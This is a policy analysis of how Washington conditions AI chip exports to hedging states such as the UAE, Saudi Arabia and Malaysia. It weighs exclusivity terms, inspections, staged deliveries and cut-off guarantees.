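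Humain has said that it will not buy Huawei equipment. It gave up much less by promising this than G42 did, because it was a new company with no Huawei servers to remove and had wanted Nvidia chips from the start. The promise also covers only Humain. Huawei's cloud facility in Riyadh still supports government services, and Semafor contrasts the UAE, which has fully committed to American chips, with Saudi Arabia, which relies on American technology but has kept warmer ties with Chinese firms.

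The condition has held for a year, but it has been easy to meet. It would be seriously tested if Huawei offered Humain a large number of chips while American licences were slow. No such offer is publicly known.

Washington has kept more control over Humain than over G42. The July rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needs a licence for each purchase, and officials can use each application to ask about Huawei or refuse. Even so, in October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts to its Nvidia plans, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At the ratio of the November approvals, 84 megawatts would hold about 29,000 chips, more than half of them for the American customer. Humain has reached roughly the arrangement the UAE accepted in May 2025, but through ordinary commerce.

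Just Security's analysts expect Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the UAE's status. Riyadh could fairly point out that its AI company, Humain, never ran on Huawei equipment and that no newspaper has accused it of helping with Chinese missiles. If Washington grants the Saudi request, it will lose the regular licence reviews, which are its main means of holding Humain to its promise.

Both Gulf companies have also tied themselves closely to one American supplier, Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, wrote in November that trouble at Nvidia could complicate both countries' plans, which gives the two governments a reason to look for a second source. G42 has been looking at other companies' chips, and MGX has invested in a Paris data centre for the French AI company Mistral. Neither involves China, and Washington has much less reason to object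 when a state hedges against American suppliers with European ones.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has no equivalent of the UAE's G42. Foreign companies, including Chinese ones, have built or rented data centres there, mostly in Johor. American officials worry less about which power Malaysia will side with than about who uses the chips there.

Malaysia's only encounter with an exclusivity condition lasted about a day. On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules because, it said, Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Six days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Ascend chips, with 3,000 of them in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks almost immediately. The trade ministry said the government had not endorsed the project, and Huawei said it had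 sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

Malaysia's retreat is weak evidence of whether the American warning worked. The warning may have caused it, since the retreat was quick and came right after the threat, and Malaysia's data centres depend on Nvidia. But if Huawei had sold nothing, there was no order to cancel, and the minister may simply have spoken too soon on behalf of a private company.

Malaysia then made firmer commitments. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included a clause on aligning with American export controls. On paper this went further than anything the UAE is known to have signed, because American controls are aimed mostly at China, and Malaysia agreed in advance to follow rules it would have no part in writing.

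In November 2026 BIS put Malaysia under its new licence requirement anyway, along with four other countries. BIS published no finding that Malaysia had broken its word, and because the rule treats all five countries alike, it is weak evidence of how BIS judged any one of them. Still, officials would have had less reason to require American licences if they had believed that Malaysia's own permits were working.

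Malaysia's export permits cover only chips that leave the country, so they do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in Johor remotely. They also would not stop Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia from buying high-end chips there. In May 2026 attention was on whether such purchases had taken place, and BIS responded by restating its licence rule for Chinese-owned buyers, Quartz (2026) reported. Malaysia may have complied fully with the non-transfer condition even if Chinese companies still gained the use of advanced chips, which the condition was mostly meant to prevent.

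Malaysia accepted its conditions, probably met them as written, and got stricter American treatment a year later. The UAE got licence-free chips, although its phone network still runs on Huawei and its AI company faces an unresolved allegation about Chinese missiles. There are decent reasons for the difference. The UAE helped in a war, invested heavily and channels its AI purchases through a few companies that American officials can watch, while Malaysia has many operators and limited means to inspect them. But a trade minister in Jakarta or Brasília deciding what to offer Washington will see that the UAE got the chips even though Malaysia was the one that signed the clause on export controls.

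## What terms an AI agreement with a hedging state should carry

The United States held Malaysia and the UAE to different standards, and people in Washington disagree about what the standard should be. Some would sell widely so that other countries build on American technology. Others would require buyers to limit their dealings with Chinese technology companies, or only to protect what they receive. The most cautious would keep the largest chip clusters and the strongest models in the United States or with close allies.

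### Sell widely

The Trump administration has argued most loudly for selling widely. *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations column, quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks saying, "We've got to let the private sector cook."

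Supporters of these sales argue that other governments will build AI data centres whatever Washington does, and that those it refuses will buy from Huawei. Each sale also denies Huawei some of the customers it needs to grow. The Gulf has money and electricity to spare, while American companies wait for permits and grid connections.

The arms record mostly undercuts the idea that a refused buyer simply goes to America's rival. Turkey turned to other NATO members, and Pakistan made do for decades with simpler Chinese weapons. Huawei would also struggle to supply large buyers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and puts American vendors' output at about 11 million. The UAE's plan for 500,000 chips a year would have taken more than 60 per cent of China's output even on the high estimate. Buying from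 America also does not keep a country away from Chinese suppliers, as Saudi Arabia's Chinese missiles show.

The argument that buyers can turn to China is stronger for small buyers. Chinese companies sell "all-in-one" machines that combine chips, software and an open model, and Huawei and iFlytek advertise one in nearly 70 countries. It contains 16 chips, so selling one in each of those countries would take about 1,120. China can easily spare that many, and a ministry that wants a translation service may need nothing bigger. American officials would gain little by making such a ministry negotiate for months. But the administration dropped the diffusion rule partly to make the Gulf's huge campuses possible, and Huawei could not have supplied enough chips for those.

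### Trade access for limits on Chinese technology

If only American companies can supply chips on that scale, Washington could ask for concessions in return. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia restrict their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies and move government services from Chinese clouds to American ones. The UAE's TAMM government platform runs on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei is helping the Saudi government build a big data platform. The article does not propose a complete break with Chinese AI, which it calls unrealistic.

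Egypt and the Philippines gave up particular Russian orders under American pressure, and G42 removed its Huawei equipment, but the UAE refused to replace a national phone network. Moving one government platform to a new cloud is a much smaller job, and American companies sell the replacement, so the demand looks achievable.

The limit on investment would be harder to enforce. Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu in 2024. Another fund could easily hold such a stake instead, just as Lunate took over G42's China fund. A useful term would have to cover every fund under the same control, and the Gulf governments would have to open their accounts to inspection.

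A Gulf negotiator could also point out that Washington now considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies, and ask why Abu Dhabi should give up shares in firms that may be allowed to buy American chips. The best answer is that American investors also face limits on backing Chinese chip and AI companies, so Washington would be asking its partner to follow a rule it applies at home.

Lawfare also calls for Gulf investment in American AI projects. Chavez (2025) warns in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that this money could pull American companies towards Emirati and Saudi priorities and influence export decisions. An official protecting a large Gulf investment in American data centres will be slower to punish a Gulf government that returns to Huawei. Washington should probably not ask for investment and for limits on ties with China in the same agreement.

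### Secure the technology and leave other ties alone

IFP comes closest to this position in its advice to the Commerce Department on promoting AI exports. It expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to keep hedging, and writes that most countries "want American technology, but not American dependency". It advises officials to drop the language of American "dominance" abroad and let companies show they can solve a buyer's problems.

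For countries that are not close allies, IFP prefers cloud services run by American companies to direct sales of chips. When foreign buyers do get large numbers of chips directly, it wants the chips kept at an approved site. The companies involved would tell BIS about any change in the chips' ownership, and BIS could audit the site and its records. Pakistan's F-16s are evidence for this approach, because they seem to have stayed reasonably safe while Pakistan moved closer to China. They also show how it can fail, because Pakistan kept American security assessors out for four years and Washington responded with a letter.

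Those who want more from partners object that the approach wastes American leverage while China is still short of chips. A company that works with both sides also gives Chinese engineers more chances to learn from American ones. Emily Harding doubted that anyone could fully keep the two apart in the UAE.

IFP is not entirely neutral about the partner's other ties. It recommends cloud services partly because customers find them hard to leave, and because a Chinese competitor would then have to match the software as well as the chips. A hedging government may notice this. Still, the agreement would contain no exclusivity condition, so the government could buy from Chinese suppliers without breaking it.

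### Keep the largest clusters and strongest models with allies

The Biden administration wrote a version of this position into its diffusion rule, which capped chip exports to about 150 countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and the Gulf states. According to CFR, supporters wanted to limit the AI capabilities of states that deal with both sides and to stop Chinese and Russian customers from renting chips there. The restrictive approach rests on the belief that large-scale compute is too dangerous to trade like other goods, and CFR compares it to Cold War efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

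Washington's refusal to relax its F-35 terms for the UAE kept the jet's secrets safe, which offers some support for strict terms in AI agreements. Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres have since added a reason to be careful about where such centres are located.

But an alliance or a close partnership does not guarantee good conduct, as Turkey's S-400 purchase and Israel's Phalcon contract with China showed. Exclusion also causes resentment. The Gulf governments were furious about the diffusion rule, and The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned that an overprotective policy could drive countries to America's adversaries. Supporters of exclusion can reply that China cannot yet fill an order for a large cluster, so the threat to switch suppliers is weakest for the goods they want to withhold.

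Chavez proposes a softer version, in which allies with strong legal institutions would get advanced compute by default if they accepted basic safeguards, such as excluding Chinese hardware. Other countries would get less, under closer American supervision. Officials would judge each case by the country's alignment, the intended use, its institutions' ability to enforce the rules, and the project's size. Unlike the diffusion rule, this approach would treat Switzerland differently from a government with no working export controls.

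The restriction should stay strict for the weights of the strongest models, which nobody can recall. For chips it depends on the terms.

### The terms a drafter can choose

| Term | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery in instalments | A partner that changes course once it has everything | Slower building and repeated negotiation |
| Approvals that expire | Officials who would rather not punish a breach | Nervous lenders, and a rush to buy before the date |
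| American operation | Hidden customers and theft of model weights | The partner's control over services it relies on |
| American ownership | Managers who return to Chinese suppliers | National pride; control may change only on paper |
| Staff on site | False records and unreported changes | Salaries and friction with the host |
| Location checks | Smuggling | Little money, but they miss remote use |
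| Limits on outside users | Chinese companies that rent the chips | Lost customers, and checks on all the others |
| Penalties fixed in law | A president who prefers to overlook a breach | Little room to reward partial compliance |
| Exit rights for the partner | Cheating by a partner that cannot leave openly | Leverage that may end sooner |

The 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42 is the most detailed model for American operation. Chavez pieced together its terms from public reports. G42 must screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities, and a joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to review compliance. Microsoft has also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" that would isolate the chips and model weights inside G42's building. If one company breaks the terms, the other can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

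Microsoft's agreement with G42 seems to cover only the cloud that Microsoft runs. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its shares in Chinese companies by its own decision, outside the agreement, so Microsoft probably could not claim a penalty if G42 bought from Huawei again for another project. A drafter who wants a commitment like that to be enforceable has to write it into the contract.

American operation of a site protects its chips better than American ownership does, because the operator controls who logs in. Ownership has more influence on the company's long-term strategy. Neither would stop a host government from seizing the site.

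Inspectors would spend most of their time on customer records and access logs. Pakistan's security plan provided for 45 Americans at $30 million a year. Chavez estimates that building the first phase of Stargate UAE could cost about $14.4 billion, so a team that expensive would add roughly 0.2 per cent to that each year. Finding qualified inspectors may be harder than paying them, since Chavez reports that the agencies responsible for licensing and enforcement lack specialists.

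Location checks are cheap enough to include in almost any agreement. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China. Location data could have exposed such a transfer, but an agreement should require that the results go to BIS as well as Nvidia.

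An AI agreement with a hedging state should make the data centre's operator, as well as the exporter, responsible for keeping out banned users. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China makes the exporter confirm that no banned user will get access, even remotely or after the sale, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. That covers the right conduct, but an exporter cannot see who logs in a year later, so the operator should have a duty too, as it does under the November rule.

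BIS's Data Center Validated End User programme already combines several of these terms. BIS clears a foreign data centre in advance, and the operator agrees to audits and to reporting how it uses the chips. As of October 2025, no Gulf operator appeared to have joined. Chavez suggests that the requirements may be too strict, or that governments prefer to negotiate their own deals. Chavez would simplify the programme and consider making it compulsory for large or risky projects.

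An expiry date means that access ends unless officials act to extend it. G42 will lose its licence-free access next April unless BIS issues a further notice, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. By contrast, penalising Pakistan for moving its F-16s required officials to act, and they did not. The UAE's own higher status has no end date, although the UAE is the only country in its group outside the multilateral export control regimes, as Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026) reports. But a short approval makes it hard to borrow for a building that will take years to pay off. A three-year approval, with a renewal decision due a year before it ends, would give lenders more certainty and still require the partner to seek renewal regularly.

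The November rule lets the Commerce Department decide whether and how to punish countries that tolerate evasion, so a partner has to guess what Washington would do. The F-35 ban on Turkey shows that a penalty fixed in law can stay in place even when a president wants to drop it. A penalty that rigid suits a grave breach, such as passing model weights to the Chinese military, but not a late report.

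For smaller breaches, the next shipment could stop automatically until the partner fixes the problem. Chavez points out that officials hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so is politically and financially damaging and comes after the harm is done. A short pause would be easier to impose, and partners would find the threat more believable.

### Half a million chips, at once or in instalments

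Suppose Washington agrees to supply 500,000 advanced chips to a hedging state. It can ship them all in the first week, or send 100,000 every ten weeks and inspect before each new shipment. The partner starts renting chips to a banned Chinese company as soon as it can. Inspectors miss this in week 10 but find it in week 20.

| When inspectors find the breach | All at once | Five instalments |
|---|---|---|
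| Chips already delivered and exposed | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips Washington can still withhold | None | 300,000 |
| Possible misuse so far, in chip-weeks | 10 million | 3 million |

A chip-week is one chip available for one week. With instalments, 100,000 chips have been available for 20 weeks and another 100,000 for ten, which makes 3 million chip-weeks. These figures are upper limits, because the partner may have rented out only some of its chips.

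Instalments also slow down an honest partner. Over the first 50 weeks it gets 15 million chip-weeks, compared with 25 million if everything arrives at once. But 500,000 chips need about 1.4 gigawatts, at the 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts used in Just Security's figures, and no government could connect that much power in the first week. The actual loss would therefore be much smaller, and almost nothing if shipments follow construction.

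The benefit depends on the quality of the inspections. If each one has a 50 per cent chance of catching a breach that began with the first shipment, the partner will on average hold about 194,000 chips when Washington stops deliveries or completes them. If the chance is 20 per cent, the average rises to about 336,000.

| Shipments received before Washington stops | Chance, if each inspection catches 50% | Chance, if each catches 20% |
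|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.8% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 10.24% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 40.96% |

Delivering the chips in instalments and having American companies operate most of them reduces the exposure further. Under the four-to-one split in the UAE's May 2025 plan, G42 would hold 40,000 chips after two instalments and the American operators 160,000. If G42 were renting to the Chinese company, Washington would have lost control of 40,000 chips, and the American operators could close any suspicious accounts at once.

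A partner can still defeat the scheme by following the terms until the fifth shipment arrives and then breaking them. Washington therefore needs something else to withhold, such as the next generation of chips, which the partner will want within a few years.

Another danger is that a site grows gradually between reviews, which Chavez calls drift. Chavez imagines a Gulf operator that starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, extra power and another building. No single change triggers a new review, but after several rounds the site is far larger than the one officials approved. An agreement can prevent this by setting a ceiling for the whole site and requiring a new review of any expansion above it, however small.

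### Why a hedging state fears a cut-off

Indonesia has avoided relying on one arms supplier since American sanctions grounded its jets, and a cutoff can stop a cloud service much sooner than a fleet of aircraft. IFP expects that governments that fear a cutoff may buy American AI but keep it out of critical operations, which would defeat much of the purpose of selling it to them.

Washington changed the UAE's terms several times in under two years, which has given partners reason to worry. The November rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who thought this business was lawful may now have to defend it.

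A partner may cheat if it fears being cut off over an unrelated dispute. In the earlier model of a conditional sale, a 30 per cent chance of such a cut-off was enough to make the buyer break the condition. With the other numbers unchanged, the buyer would comply if it thought the chance was below 15 per cent. A credible promise not to use supplies as leverage in other disputes would therefore help Washington as well as the partner.

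Some fears concern data and control more than supply. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Asian and Pacific governments in August 2025 that Washington wanted them to have "the AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization" they demanded. IFP suggests putting data centres in the partner's country and using confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while the chip processes it. It also suggests giving partners tools to test American models themselves. These measures could reassure a health ministry that an American company cannot read its records, but they would not prevent the company from closing the ministry's account.

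To address that fear, an agreement could list the breaches that justify a cut-off and exclude disputes over trade, oil or votes at the United Nations. It could guarantee hospitals and other essential services six months' notice, except in a narrowly defined emergency. The partner would get its data back and keep any models it had trained. Washington could also promise repairs and software updates for chips already delivered, as long as the partner used them as agreed.

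The Microsoft–G42 agreement suggests one way to back up such promises. Washington is unlikely to let arbitrators in London review its export decisions, but an American cloud company could agree to refund prepaid service if it lost its licence through no fault of the customer. The company would charge more for taking on that risk. Chavez also proposes that close allies help set and enforce the security standards, and a trusted hedging state could eventually do the same. The state's inspectors would then know what the Americans were looking for and why.

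Exit rights would let a partner end the agreement by giving notice, without breaching it. The partner could then sell the chips to a buyer on a list agreed in advance, or keep them and remain bound by the ban on renting them to certain customers. Turkey has had to ask Moscow for permission to part with its S-400s, so a government choosing a supplier may well value a clear way out. Washington would lose some leverage over a partner that left, but it would have notice and could stop further shipments, whereas a partner that stays and cheats may go undetected for months.

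No president can bind the next one, so a promise about cut-offs, like a penalty, would be more reliable in a law. Congress would insist on an exception for emergencies, and a careful partner would still keep a fallback, which could be an open model, perhaps a Chinese one, running on chips the partner already owns. American negotiators have little reason to forbid this, since a ministry with a fallback is more likely to use American AI for serious work.
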